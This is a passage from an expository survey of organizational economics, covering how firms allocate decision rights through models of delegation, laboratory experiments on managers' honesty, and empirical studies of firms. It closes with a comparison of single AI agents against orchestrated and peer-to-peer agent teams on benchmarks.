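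In a simpler case without limits on messages, a part is worth 1 to the firm, and its supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the firm deals with the supplier directly, its best offer is 0.5, which the supplier accepts half the time, so the firm earns 0.25 on average. If the firm pays a manager for each part he obtains, he keeps a margin too. The firm's best payment is then 0.5, the manager offers the supplier 0.25, and the firm earns only 0.125 on average. But the firm could sell the manager the job by charging him 0.25 in advance and paying him 1 per part. He would then offer the supplier 0.5, and the firm would earn 0.25 again.

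This works only if the firm contracts with the manager before he deals with the supplier, and if he can afford the fee and does not mind the risk. If he also makes parts himself, he will buy too few from the supplier, since in-house production earns him more. The firm must then observe either how much he produces or what he pays the supplier, so that it can subsidize outside purchases. Where these conditions fail, central contracting can be better even with few messages. The result also does not rule out that a centralized firm could do as well by holding several rounds of communication.

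The same conditions allow delegation through many layers. According to the survey, *Incentives and Coordination in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 2001) describes a scheme in which cost reports go up from level to level, managers add up the reports they receive, and production targets come back down. Each department is a profit center, and its output is valued at what the manager above is willing to pay, on the same principle as a Groves payment. The scheme performs as well as the best centralized contract, but it assumes that the technology divides into departments and subdepartments that match the hierarchy, and it is vulnerable to collusion.

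### Evidence that the listener can check

Now suppose payments are impossible, but managers can document local tastes with evidence that they can withhold but not fake. If a manager shows nothing, the listener can treat his market as average, which is zero. An American manager whose market is at 2 would like headquarters to believe it is at 3, or his Japanese colleague to believe it is at 6. In either case he would rather the listener believe 2 than zero, so he shows his evidence.

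Both residual variance shares are then zero, and the two structures differ only because the managers' decisions are biased. At λ = δ = 1, the loss is 0.400 under centralization and 0.444 under decentralization. At λ = 0.6, the losses are 0.400 and 0.402. Centralization now does better at any bias above 1/2, and the threshold of 17/28 no longer applies. This requires everyone to know that the managers have the evidence. If a manager might have none, the listener can't be sure what his silence means.

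Managers may also need to be motivated to gather the evidence. In the model in Liu and Migrow's *Designing organizations in volatile markets*, the case for centralization depends on managers knowing how headquarters weighs each division's performance. If they are uncertain, centralization can motivate them poorly, especially when coordination is very important, and decentralization can then be optimal however strong the need for coordination. Liu and Migrow say that volatile exchange rates and changing prospects for different products may make the relative return to operating in different markets uncertain.

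The two-division model shows why such uncertainty matters. Suppose a selfish manager can learn his market's taste at a cost and then prove it. If he does not, that taste does not affect decisions under either design. The table shows, in units of σ², how much his division gains if he learns it. In the middle column, headquarters will put 90 percent of the weight on one division's profit, and the managers think each division is equally likely to be the favorite.

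| δ | Headquarters weighs both equally | Headquarters will favor one division | Managers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Managers have slightly more reason to learn when they report to a headquarters they know is impartial than when they make the decisions themselves. They have less reason to learn if they are unsure whether headquarters will be impartial. If learning costs 0.7σ² at δ = 1, for example, managers who make the decisions will learn, and those who report to an unpredictable headquarters will not. A manager gains little from proving what his market wants if headquarters then fits both designs to the other market. This uncertainty matters less when δ is small, because headquarters still fits each design mostly to its own market.

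### Authority in repeated dealings

An organization that cannot write its promises into a contract may still keep them because its members will deal with each other again. Rantakari's *Relational Influence* studies this with a single adviser who always wants projects approved. His advice would be worthless if he gave it only once, but when he advises repeatedly, the fear of losing influence can keep him honest. The principal rewards his honesty by approving mediocre projects more often than she would like.

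With two interdependent tasks, repeated dealings also affect who should know what. Rantakari (2018), in *Simon Says?*, a preliminary draft, describes two subordinates who each period either cooperate or pursue an opportunity of their own. Each opportunity is good or poor with equal probability. One set of payoffs from his examples is:

| | The other cooperates | The other pursues his own opportunity |
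|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −0.5 if one's own opportunity is good, 0.5 if it is poor |
| Pursue one's own opportunity | 2.1 if it is good, 1.1 if it is poor | 0.6 |

The best plan is for both agents to cooperate unless exactly one has a good opportunity. That agent then pursues it, and the other accommodates him. No contract can enforce this plan. If either agent breaks it, cooperation ends and both earn 0.6 from then on. Patience, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much next period's payoff is worth today.

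Suppose each subordinate pays 0.1 to learn about his own opportunity. If they share what they learn, resisting is hardest when both opportunities are good, because each knows he could take 2.1 instead of 1. They resist only if their patience is at least 0.71.

Under authority, a superior with no stake in the tasks investigates instead, at a slightly higher cost of 0.12 per task. She tells each subordinate only what to do. A subordinate told to cooperate knows that his opportunity has only a one-in-three chance of being good. Checking would cost him 0.1 and would usually be wasted, so a patience of 0.65 is enough to sustain the best plan.

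The superior can also act as a mediator. The subordinates investigate their own tasks and report to her privately. When both opportunities are good, she sometimes tells one subordinate to pursue his own and the other to cooperate. The second does not know what she told the first. If the first is pursuing his opportunity, the second is due compensation, which he might forfeit by disobeying. Because of this risk, he obeys at levels of patience where open discussion would fail.

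Rantakari's conditions imply the following average payoffs per subordinate, after the cost of information:

| Patience | Subordinates share information | Subordinates report to a mediator | Superior investigates and instructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.025 | 1.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Patient subordinates do not need a superior, and her higher costs make her a poor choice. When patience falls to 0.50, subordinates who know they both have good opportunities can no longer cooperate at all, but the superior can still get at least one of them to cooperate. However, she has to ask less of them than the best plan requires, because she would lose her authority if she gave an order they would disobey.

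When patience falls further, the superior can tell a subordinate to cooperate only if his opportunity is poor. Her instruction then reveals that the opportunity is poor, which she wanted to hide, and it is cheaper for the subordinates to investigate for themselves. Rantakari concludes that authority is best only when patience is intermediate and the superior's cost disadvantage is not too large.

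In the draft, the superior is disinterested, and the payments she receives just cover her costs on average. The published version, *Simon says?* (Rantakari, 2025), makes one of the two players the other's superior. The main advantage of authority is still that the superior controls what the subordinate knows, but the main disadvantage is now that she is tempted to exploit his ignorance. *Governance and Management of Autonomous Organizations* (2026) also finds a drawback to authority when an organization governs itself. Such an organization is efficient only if a few agents hold managerial power permanently, and they stay motivated only if they earn strictly more than their subordinates.

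## Laboratory experiments

The models assume that managers work out how much exaggeration is profitable and that listeners correct for it. Experimenters can test this in a laboratory by paying participants according to the model's profit formulas. Because the experimenters draw the local conditions themselves, they can compare every message and decision with the true conditions.

### The two-division model with students

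Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2019), in *Communication and behavior in organizations*, ran the model with 238 undergraduates at a university in Mexico City. In each period, participants playing managers saw a taste drawn at random between −1 and 1 and sent a message, also a number in that range. Under centralization, a third participant played headquarters and lost the average of the managers' losses. Managers lost points only for their own division, so λ was 1. The need for coordination, δ, was 1/3 in half the treatments and 3 in the rest. Participants played two practice periods and 15 paid ones, with new anonymous partners each time.

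After the decisions, participants also guessed the tastes they had not seen and lost points for errors. The average squared error of these guesses, divided by the variance of the tastes, gives the residual variance share S. The predictions in the table come from the formulas for S and b with λ = 1. The last two rows compare how far messages were from the truth with the exaggeration that would have earned the sender the most if listeners had believed every message.

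| | Between managers, δ = 1/3 | Between managers, δ = 3 | To headquarters, δ = 1/3 | To headquarters, δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, predicted | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| S, from the guesses | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| S, if listeners had believed every message | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| S, without apparent missing minus signs | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Most profitable average exaggeration | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
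| Actual average distance from the truth | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Managers exaggerated much less than would have been profitable. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2019), in their *Supplement to "Communication and behavior in organizations"*, report that 75 of the 238 participants never sent a false number, and between 58 and 72 percent of messages were exactly true, depending on the treatment. The distances in the last row include typing errors, so deliberate exaggeration was even smaller.

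Yet listeners ended up knowing less than predicted. In all four treatments, their guesses were worse than if they had believed every message. Some listeners distrusted honest messages. Other participants, both senders and listeners, seem to have forgotten to type a minus sign, which matters a lot because losses grow with the square of the error. Leaving out those cases brings S close to the prediction, but this is weak support for the theory. In the model, information is lost because managers report only wide intervals, whereas these students mostly reported their exact tastes and occasionally sent something far from the truth.

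When δ was 1/3, managers communicated more information to headquarters than to each other, as predicted. At δ = 3 the estimates show the opposite, but the one for headquarters has a standard error of 0.21, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A greater need for coordination improved communication between managers, as predicted. It was also predicted to worsen communication with headquarters, and the averages move in that direction, but the change is not statistically significant.

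### How listeners used the messages

The larger departure from the theory came after the messages. Evdokimov and Garfagnini estimated how much weight decision-makers put on each taste, given what they believed about it, and worked out which need for coordination would have justified those weights. Converted to δ, the results are:

| Decision-maker | True δ | δ implied by the decisions |
|---|---|---|
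| Headquarters | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Headquarters | 3 | 0.55 |
| Managers | 0.33 | 1.07 |
| Managers | 3 | 15.6 |

Headquarters gave coordination too little weight, and managers gave it too much. At δ = 1/3, headquarters should have put 71 percent of the weight for each design on the taste of its market, but put 95 percent. Managers should have put 75 percent directly on the taste they had seen, but put 49 percent. This reversed the usual strengths of the two structures. Headquarters fitted the designs to local tastes better than the managers did, with an average squared error of 0.08 against 0.22, but left the designs further apart, with an average squared gap of 0.52 against 0.32.

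At δ = 3 the managers had the opposite problem. On average they put 56 percent of the weight on the other market's taste and 44 percent on their own. Two managers who each fully match the other market's taste end up as far apart as two who ignore each other.

Participants also differed widely around these averages. At δ = 3, headquarters' average weights would produce an average squared gap of about 0.07 between the designs, but the actual figure was 0.26. Some participants chose a single compromise for both markets, while others gave each market nearly what its manager asked for.

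The losses, per unit of total variance as before, were:

| δ | Structure | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Centralization | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | Decentralization | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 3 | Centralization | 0.53 | 3.17 |
| 3 | Decentralization | 0.56 | 3.04 |

A team that ignored all the messages and always set both designs at zero would have lost 1. At δ = 3, the participants lost about three times as much, so on balance their attempts to use local information did harm. Evdokimov and Garfagnini attribute 94 percent of the excess over the predicted loss to badly weighted decisions and 6 percent to poor communication.

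Centralization earned more than decentralization at δ = 1/3, but the difference was only marginally significant, and neither clearly earned more at δ = 3. The experiment had little power to confirm the predicted ranking. At δ = 1/3, the predicted lead is 0.014, while the standard error of the measured difference is about 0.12. The experiment also does not test whether the ranking reverses, because with selfish managers, the model of Alonso and colleagues favors decentralization only below δ = 0.193, and both treatments used higher values.

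### Why the weights went wrong

To check whether participants had simply misunderstood the formulas, Evdokimov and Garfagnini ran two more treatments with 60 students, setting δ = 3 and showing everyone both tastes. The implied δ was 3.4 for managers and 2.2 for headquarters. Neither differs significantly from 3, so the same formulas caused no systematic error once the uncertainty was gone.

This suggests that in both mistakes, people gave too much weight to the loss they were unsure about. When managers decide, that is the coordination loss, and when headquarters decides, it is the adaptation loss.

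Concern for the other players does not explain this. Headquarters was already maximizing joint profit, and generous managers would also have distorted their decisions when the tastes were public. Risk aversion explains only part of it. In simulations, reasonable degrees of risk aversion account for 4 to 17 percent of the excess gap that headquarters left between the designs. Adding a strong aversion to ambiguity (a dislike of unknown odds) raises this to 16 to 50 percent.

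Gift exchange is a simpler possible explanation. A listener may reward a colleague for sharing information by moving the design towards what the colleague asked for, which would make headquarters adapt too much and managers give way too much, as they did. The extra treatments cannot separate this explanation from ambiguity, because when everyone can see the tastes, there is neither ambiguity nor information to reward. Messages from a computer of unknown accuracy could separate them, because the ambiguity would remain but there would be no colleague to reward.

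### Two agents who know what the manager does not

In the two-division model each manager knows a different fact, but in another set of experiments both agents know the same fact and have opposed interests. Cooper and Brandts (2018), in *Truth Be Told*, describe the problem as a choice of product types for two divisions. Brandts and Cooper (2025), in *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*, study such a problem with 567 students at the University of Valencia.

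Two agents each end up with an option from 1 to 5. The state of the world is also a number from 1 to 5, with each equally likely, and only the agents know it. An agent earns 54 points, minus 14 for each step between the two agents' options, 7 for each step between his option and his favorite, and 4 for each step between his option and the state. One agent's favorite is 5 and the other's is 1. The manager earns the sum of the agents' points.

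The agents earn the most in total, always 80, when both choices equal the state. Choosing 3 every time is safe and pays both agents equally, but earns only 70.4 on average. An agent gains 7 and loses at most 4 when the common choice moves one step towards his favorite, so he has a reason to misreport the state to a manager who decides. Brandts and Cooper prove that, setting aside mixed strategies, such a manager learns nothing useful in equilibrium and always chooses 3. When the agents decide, any matching pair of choices is an equilibrium, including the best one.

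Each treatment had 27 groups of three, who stayed together for 18 rounds. Participants could send no messages, choose from a fixed set, or chat freely for two minutes. A later treatment, discussed below, offered a larger set of fixed messages. The results for the last nine rounds are:

| Who decides | Communication | Choices match | Joint earnings | Share of possible gain over always choosing 3 |
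|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | None | 70% | 61.4 | −108% |
| Agents | Fixed messages between agents | 78% | 65.7 | −58% |
| Agents | Fixed advice from the manager | 70% | 64.4 | −77% |
| Agents | Chat between agents | 98% | 72.2 | 14% |
| Agents | Chat that includes the manager | 91% | 71.6 | 3% |
| Manager | Fixed messages | 99.6% | 71.7 | 7% |
| Manager | Larger set of fixed messages | 97% | 71.3 | −5% |
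| Manager | Chat | 100% | 75.2 | 44% |

Joint earnings depended on which states came up, so always choosing 3 would have earned slightly more than 70.4 in these rounds. Only the manager who could both chat and decide did significantly better than that.

*Behavioral Aspects of Communication in Organizations*, a survey of such experiments, concludes that communication helps firms to coordinate efficiently. Here fixed messages did not significantly help agents who decided for themselves. Chat did help them, but mainly by letting them agree on the safe option. When the state was not 3, only 34 percent of their agreements were to match it, although both agents knew the state. Matching the state would have paid each agent more on average, but in most rounds it would have paid one agent more than the other.

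When the manager joined the chat as an adviser, results varied widely between groups. Four of these groups earned the maximum in the last nine rounds, the same number as when the manager could both chat and decide. But five of the nine worst groups with chat also had an adviser. Groups did better when the manager proposed following the state, but many managers did not do so. Because results varied so much, the difference in earnings between managers who advised and managers who decided is not statistically significant.

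### Why agents told the truth

With fixed messages, agents reporting to a manager told the truth 58 percent of the time, whereas uninformative reports would be true only 20 percent of the time. But agents told the truth 88 percent of the time when the state was their favorite option and 25 percent of the time when it was their least favorite.

Managers did not take full advantage of this honesty. When two agents with opposite interests sent the same report, it was true 98 percent of the time. Managers did not act on 18 percent of these matching reports, and in those cases they earned 66.6 instead of 79.6. If they had followed every matching report and otherwise chosen 3, they would have averaged 73.1 over the whole experiment instead of 70.8. Unlike the headquarters in the Mexican experiment, they could have done better without any difficult weighting.

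In the last nine rounds, agents lied about the state 1 percent of the time when they could chat, compared with 42 percent with fixed messages. At least one agent revealed the state in 68 percent of all conversations, and agents were as likely to reveal a state that hurt them as one that helped them.

Several explanations for honesty fail to account for this difference. If agents were honest with fixed messages only because they had not noticed that lying pays, they should have lied more with practice, but the share of true messages was 58 percent in both halves. An aversion to lying equivalent to more than 3 points per step could make full honesty an equilibrium, but it does not explain why chat should strengthen that aversion. Protecting a reputation does not seem to be the main reason either. Brandts and Cooper changed the groups between rounds in additional treatments without chat, and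 the results did not differ significantly.

Chat also lets people do things that fixed messages do not, such as asking for the truth or exposing a lie. The treatment with the larger set of messages gave 27 new groups these options. For 45 seconds, managers could press buttons to ask for the state and for honesty, and agents could report the state, stay silent, vouch for the other agent or accuse him of lying. Lies fell only to 29 percent. Agents exposed 79 percent of initial lies, but no liar then changed his report to the truth. A manager's request for the truth raised the chance of learning the state by about 19 percentage points. Such requests cannot explain the honesty in the chats, though, because managers there hardly ever made them.

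The remaining explanation is something about writing freely. Brandts and Cooper suggest that people may express nuances they can't convey by pressing buttons, or that conversation may make them feel closer to one another and more ashamed to lie. Their treatments do not separate these two possibilities.

Brandts and Cooper infer that the theory may underestimate centralization because it assumes that people lie more than they do. It is unclear whether this carries over to the two-division model, because the Mexican students could send only numbers. Poor communication caused just 6 percent of their excess loss, which suggests that chat would help little. But the badly weighted decisions also disappeared when everyone saw the tastes, so trusted messages might improve the decisions as well.

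### Students, short games and assigned authority

Experiments with students who have read the payoff formulas and passed a quiz on them are a fair test of whether people find the equilibrium decisions unaided. The students did not find them, and 15 periods of practice mostly failed to correct their weights. Only the managers at δ = 1/3 moved clearly towards the right weights. An executive who has set budgets for the same divisions for ten years has had far more feedback and has analysts to catch sign errors, so the size of the losses in the laboratory is a poor guide to their size in firms.

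The findings on honesty are even harder to apply to real organizations. The Mexican students each began with 210 pesos and lost 46.5 on average, at a time when a 15-kilometer taxi ride cost about 80. A division manager has more to gain from distorting a forecast, which may earn him a bonus or save a plant, but he also has more to lose because he will face the same superior next year. An experiment that lasts about an hour and has small stakes cannot show which effect is stronger.

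Both experiments also assigned the decision rights, so they show what happens under each structure but not whether a headquarters would hand over a decision when it should, or a manager would give one up. If people value being in charge for its own sake, a firm could keep a structure that everyone knows earns less. Brandts and Cooper name Fehr and colleagues (2013) and Bartling and colleagues (2014) as the leading experiments on control and delegation.

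## Evidence from firms

Firms choose how to allocate decision rights, whereas in laboratory experiments the experimenter assigns them. Data from firms can therefore show which structure firms choose in which circumstances, and sometimes how well it works.

### What a test has to measure

In the two-division model, a greater need for coordination favors centralization only if managers are biased enough. The table shows how much centralizing would lower the expected loss, per unit of total variance. A negative number means centralizing would raise the loss.

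| Own-division bias λ | δ = 0.1 | δ = 1 | δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.005 | −0.002 | −0.0001 |
| 0.75 | −0.008 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| 1 | −0.008 | 0.040 | 0.014 |

Even with very biased managers, the advantage of centralization shrinks again when the need for coordination (δ) is high, so a study that compared only firms with moderate and very high needs might find that a greater need for coordination goes with less centralization. Rantakari calls centralization and aligned incentives substitutes, so firms whose managers have a stake in each other's results should centralize less.

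To test this, researchers need to know how much a firm's units depend on one another, what their managers are rewarded for, and who makes the decisions. Decision rights are especially hard to observe. *Location of Decision-Rights Within Multinational Firms* covers 28,386 foreign subsidiaries of US companies and uses the main currency each one declares in its accounting as a sign of how independently it operates. In *Price Delegation and Performance Pay*, Lo, Dessein and colleagues (2016) look at the maximum discount that firms let salespeople offer.

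Comparing the profits of centralized and decentralized firms can be misleading, because firms choose their structures. With selfish managers, for example, a firm with δ = 0.1 that decentralizes loses 0.158, and one with δ = 1 that centralizes loses 0.460. Comparing the two might suggest that centralizing nearly triples the loss, although each firm has chosen the better structure for its δ.

Differences in suppliers' ability can also make delegation look more effective than it is. In the model in *Come Together* (Alfaro, Bloom and colleagues, 2018), a firm that owns its suppliers learns how able they are before it decides whether to delegate to them. If it delegates to the able ones, they will perform better even if delegation contributes nothing. Firms may also choose badly. Dessein and Holden (2021) point to experiments in which people give up earnings to keep control. If executives do the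 same, we cannot tell from firms' choices which structures earn more.

### Who buys the computers

In 2006, Airbus found that wiring made in Hamburg did not fit the A380 aircraft it was assembling in Toulouse, because the two plants used incompatible versions of the same design software. The mistake delayed the aircraft by two years and cost $6.1 billion in lost profits. But software chosen by headquarters may suit a plant so badly that its staff work around it. *Delegation in Multi‐Establishment Firms* (McElheran, 2014) studies how US manufacturers handle this tradeoff.

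A commercial survey in 1998 asked establishments with more than 100 employees whether local managers or the parent company had authority to buy information technology, such as servers and business software. McElheran matched the answers to census data on about 6,700 plants in more than 3,000 firms. Firms that had to coordinate production across plants were significantly less likely to delegate. Plants were more likely to have authority if they accounted for a large share of the firm's sales or made products outside its main business.

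Most firms delegated to some plants and not to others, which fits Rantakari's uneven structures better than a simple choice between centralization and decentralization. The result for sales also fits his finding that a larger division should have more authority. But these are correlations, and neither the survey nor the census records what firms rewarded plant managers for. The study therefore cannot show whether the need for coordination leads to centralization only where managers are biased.

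Larger firms delegated less, which is surprising if headquarters has limited time to process information. McElheran suggests in her summary for Communications of the ACM that large firms find it harder to keep track of what local managers do. Large firms may also centralize to buy in bulk. The working-paper version, *Delegation in Multi-Establishment Firms*, also links large technology budgets to centralization. Delegation was more common in firms that had grown through mergers or still used old systems, so some plants may have had authority only because their firms had not yet centralized it.

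### Departments in twelve Tokyo stores

Dessein, Lo and Minami (2021), in *Coordination and Organization Design*, come closer to a direct test. They surveyed all 189 managers of departments, such as fish or womenswear, in twelve large stores of one Japanese retailer, and 168 gave usable answers. They measured each manager's authority by how many of fifteen listed tasks, including pricing, ordering and marketing, belonged to the manager's job. Managers also rated, from 1 to 7, how much their job depended on smooth coordination with other departments and how unpredictable local demand was.

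In the model behind the study, a department manager sees every local shock, while headquarters notices only some of them, say half. Headquarters can respond without confusing the other departments, but they may not hear about a manager's response in time. Let L be the expected cost of this confusion relative to the cost of failing to adapt. A manager who takes the whole cost into account moves 1/(1 + L) of the way towards what local conditions require, and the store loses L/(1 + L) per unit of variance. If headquarters decides, the store loses 0.5, the half of the variance that headquarters misses. The store therefore loses less with the manager deciding when L = 0.5 (0.33) and more when L = 2 (0.67).

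More volatile demand raises both losses in proportion, which widens the gap between them. In the two-division model, this could not change which structure was better. Here, the cost of carrying out a task at each level also varies by task, and a wider gap outweighs the cost difference between levels more often. More volatility should therefore lead to more delegation where the need for coordination is low and more centralization where it is high.

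The results match this prediction. Each extra point of need for coordination went with half a task less authority. Each extra point of unpredictability changed the number of tasks by about

2.06 − 0.33 × (need for coordination)

so managers with a rating of 4 had 0.74 more tasks, and those with a rating of 7 had about 0.26 fewer. Going from low to high unpredictability was associated with 28 percent more tasks where the need for coordination was low and 10 percent fewer where it was high.

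Dessein and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the ratings of unpredictability with the gap between actual and planned monthly sales. But the two measures are almost uncorrelated, so they may reflect different kinds of volatility. Managers also had more authority when they had more experience than the superior who worked most closely with their department, whatever the need for coordination. This fits the idea that a less informed superior should delegate more.

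All the managers work for one company in one metropolitan area, so differences between firms in size or between countries in trust cannot explain the results. Volatility did not reduce authority more in departments with many subordinates, as it probably would have if managers in volatile departments had less authority because they were too busy for extra tasks. The pattern also held after accounting for managers' personalities. Stores may still have given more tasks to people they expected to handle them well, for reasons the survey did not measure.

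The evidence on individual tasks is weaker. The pattern appeared only in the five tasks, including marketing and e-commerce, that the study classed as needing the most coordination. Stores were also more likely to centralize these five, but that finding is partly built into the measure. The five were the tasks with the lowest average ratings when managers rated their discretion in coordinating each task with colleagues, and the study counted a zero whenever a task was not part of the job. A task that stores rarely delegated would therefore get a low average however much coordination it needed.

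All the managers also had the same pay scheme, so the study has no comparison between strong and weak incentives to favor one's own department. The nearest substitute is the managers' ambition. Those who hoped to become company executives had more tasks, perhaps because they cared more about the whole store or because they asked for more responsibility.

### Too many sizes of detergent

In *Too Many Products*, Thomas (2010) tested a different prediction, that biased managers with decision rights coordinate too little. Between 2000 and 2003, Procter & Gamble and Unilever had a manager for each detergent brand in each western European country. These managers chose the local product range, and their rewards depended on the brand's local performance. Production was more centralized, so every extra variety added costs that the local manager did not fully bear. For example, Procter & Gamble sold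 concentrated Ariel liquid in a 30-wash pack in Britain and a 35-wash pack in Germany, although both came from the same plant.

Some of this variety may be worth its cost, because tastes differ. Thomas used household purchase records from Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain to estimate how shoppers value brands, formats, pack sizes and prices. She then simulated replacing a local pack with a close substitute the company already sold in another country. If the brand's profit before fixed costs did not fall significantly, and no other country in the data sold the old pack, the company could stop making it and save the fixed cost. By this test, Unilever could have dropped up to 7 of its 23 Surf varieties in Britain, Italy and Spain, and Procter & Gamble up to 6 of its 31 Ariel varieties.

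However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate losses. Surf's estimated British revenue in the sample was €14,340, with a two-standard-error range of €12,175 to €16,505. The method detected a drop to €8,312 when Thomas replaced a 36-wash pack of tablets with a 5-wash pack of powder, but it could easily miss a drop of 5 percent. Whether dropping a variety is profitable then depends on its fixed cost, which the simulations do not measure.

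Even if the companies made too many varieties, they were not necessarily wrong to decentralize. In the two-division model, managers who decide for themselves coordinate less well than headquarters would, even when decentralization is the better structure. Thomas had no centralized detergent company for comparison. She notes that managers who find it difficult to communicate could produce the same excess variety, so her result does not prove that selfishness caused it.

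### Technology that informs and technology that connects

Garicano's theory predicts that easier access to knowledge moves decisions down the hierarchy and easier communication moves them up. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, tested this in American and European manufacturing firms. Plant managers had more say over investment, hiring, new products and marketing if their plant had enterprise resource planning software, which brings together current data on orders, stocks, production and staff. Production workers with computer-aided design and manufacturing tools had more say over their own tasks and pace. Both plant managers and workers had less autonomy in firms with internal data networks.

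Firms might install planning software because they have already decentralized. To address this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the first major vendor of this software began, since firms nearby were more likely to adopt it. For internal networks, they used differences in telecommunications costs caused by national regulation. These differences matter more in industries that rely heavily on networks. Both methods strengthened the results, but the methods are valid only if distance and regulation affect autonomy through the technology alone. Bloom and colleagues controlled for workers' education, but firms near Walldorf might share habits of management or trust that encourage delegation.

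Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with planning software, even though the software can also show headquarters what is happening in each plant, and a fully informed headquarters does better than biased managers in the two-division model. This suggests that the software helped plant managers more than it helped headquarters. Networks connect plants to each other as well as to headquarters, so they could have made it easier for managers to coordinate as equals, but the link to headquarters seems to have mattered more in these firms.

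### Decentralized firms in a recession

A crisis may make local knowledge more valuable, or it may require hard decisions that only headquarters will make. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, compared these two views using data on firms in ten OECD countries and on US establishments. In the sectors that the Great Recession of 2008–09 hit hardest, firms that had delegated more power to plant managers before the crisis did better than centralized firms and were more likely to survive. Aghion and colleagues estimate that such differences in organization account for about 15 percent of the variation in countries' growth after the crisis.

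Decentralization was measured before the recession, so the recession cannot have caused it. But firms that delegated may also have had more capable managers or more trust between their members. Dessein and colleagues cite earlier work by Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen on trust as an influence on delegation. Trust could by itself help a firm through a crisis, for example by making it easier to agree on cuts. But it would explain the result only if it helped more in the hardest-hit sectors than elsewhere. Aghion and colleagues concluded that neither managers' fear of bankruptcy nor changes in the cost of coordination explained the advantage.

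The recession study's result seems to conflict with the Tokyo finding that volatility can favor centralization, but Dessein and colleagues point out that the theory behind the recession study leaves out coordination. In that theory, turbulence only makes it harder for headquarters to know what a plant manager has done. Both studies imply that a less informed headquarters should delegate more. The recession study also reports an average across firms, so firms with a great need for coordination could still show the opposite effect.

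### General Motors and BP

Two company histories illustrate how incentives and communication can change together, though neither is a test of the theory. In 1923, Alfred Sloan set up a General Technical Committee at General Motors where engineers from different divisions could exchange information. According to Alonso and colleagues, the committee mostly passed on information, and the division managers kept their authority. Before 1918, some of these managers had contracts for a share of their own division's profits, but the company's bonus plan then tied their rewards to the profits of the whole corporation. In the model, these changes correspond to a lower λ and a way for managers to communicate, both of which favor leaving decisions with the divisions.

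This account relies heavily on Sloan's memoir. In *The Struggle for Control of the Modern Corporation*, the sociologist Robert Freeland explains the company's reorganizations between 1924 and 1970 differently. He argues that for much of this time General Motors deliberately departed from the textbook separation between corporate policy and divisional operations because it needed the division managers' consent. If he is right, the company sometimes reallocated authority to win cooperation, so its structure at any given time is a poor guide to how much coordination its products required.

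BP faced a similar problem in the early 1990s, when it divided its exploration business into about 50 semi-autonomous units. At first, managers were accountable mainly for their own unit's results and had little reason to help the others. BP then placed them in peer groups with managers who faced similar problems, and changed their rewards to also count help given to other units. In the two-division model, reducing the managers' bias in this way can help more than centralizing. But BP introduced the peer groups and the new rewards in the same reform, so no one can tell from its history how much each contributed.

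## AI agents with a common task: orchestrators and peer-to-peer teams

An *AI agent* is a program built around a language model. It reads a task, then uses tools such as web search and reads the results until it has an answer. The builder of a team of agents decides what each agent sees, which messages it can send and whose output counts, and can keep a complete record of every run. Researchers can therefore compare structures on identical tasks, which they cannot do with firms. If all the agents receive the same task and none has a reward of its own, the group is close to what Marschak meant by a team.

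### One task, four arrangements

Suppose a user asks how a planned merger will affect the buyer's profits. A single agent might search the news, then the regulatory filings, and then work out the effect on operations. Everything it finds stays in its *context*, the text the model can read at one time. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared this with four ways of using several agents:

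| Arrangement | What an agent sees | What passes between agents | Who settles the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | The task and its own findings | Nothing | Nobody; a program joins the answers together |
| Orchestrated team | A worker sees its own part, and the orchestrator sees the workers' reports | Instructions to workers, reports back | The orchestrator |
| Peer-to-peer team | The task, its own findings and everyone's messages | Findings and objections | The agents, by consensus |
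| Hybrid | As in an orchestrated team, plus some messages from other workers | Both kinds of message | The orchestrator |

In the merger example, an orchestrator could assign one worker to the news, one to the filings and one to the operations. The worker on the filings may read a hundred pages and report one paragraph. The details left out of that paragraph never reach the orchestrator, just as some information never reached headquarters when the channel was noisy.

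Team theory only partly applies to AI agents with a common task, because it takes dispersed information as given. In these systems, the builder chooses to divide the material among agents, though a single agent could have read all of it. Team theory doesn't explain this choice, because better information never hurts a team. The reason must be limited capacity, as with Radner's processors, since an agent's context is finite and several agents can read at the same time.

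Agents also fall short of the best decision rules. They misread documents and lose track of facts, so it helps to have another agent check their work. Team theory doesn't model such checks, but Sah and Stiglitz's model of fallible evaluators does. Finally, most of these tasks require one answer, whereas the two divisions chose two designs. Peer-to-peer agents therefore share one decision, instead of each having the right to make its own.

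### Six benchmarks and 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A configuration is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. Four benchmarks had 45 configurations each, and the other two had 40 because Anthropic had withdrawn one of the models. Most teams had three working agents, and all arrangements used the same tools and task prompts.

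Every arrangement also had the same reasoning budget, averaging 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. A single agent took about 7 turns and an orchestrated team about 28, so the single agent had roughly 670 tokens per turn and the team 170.

The budgets are only loosely matched. The published settings allow a single agent 10 steps, the three peers 27 between them, and an orchestrator's workers 45. The reported success per token also implies that orchestrated and peer-to-peer teams used about three times as many tokens overall as a single agent, probably because the budget leaves out the tokens agents use to read each other's messages. Since the teams had more resources, the cases where they did worse than a single agent are stronger evidence than the cases where they did better.

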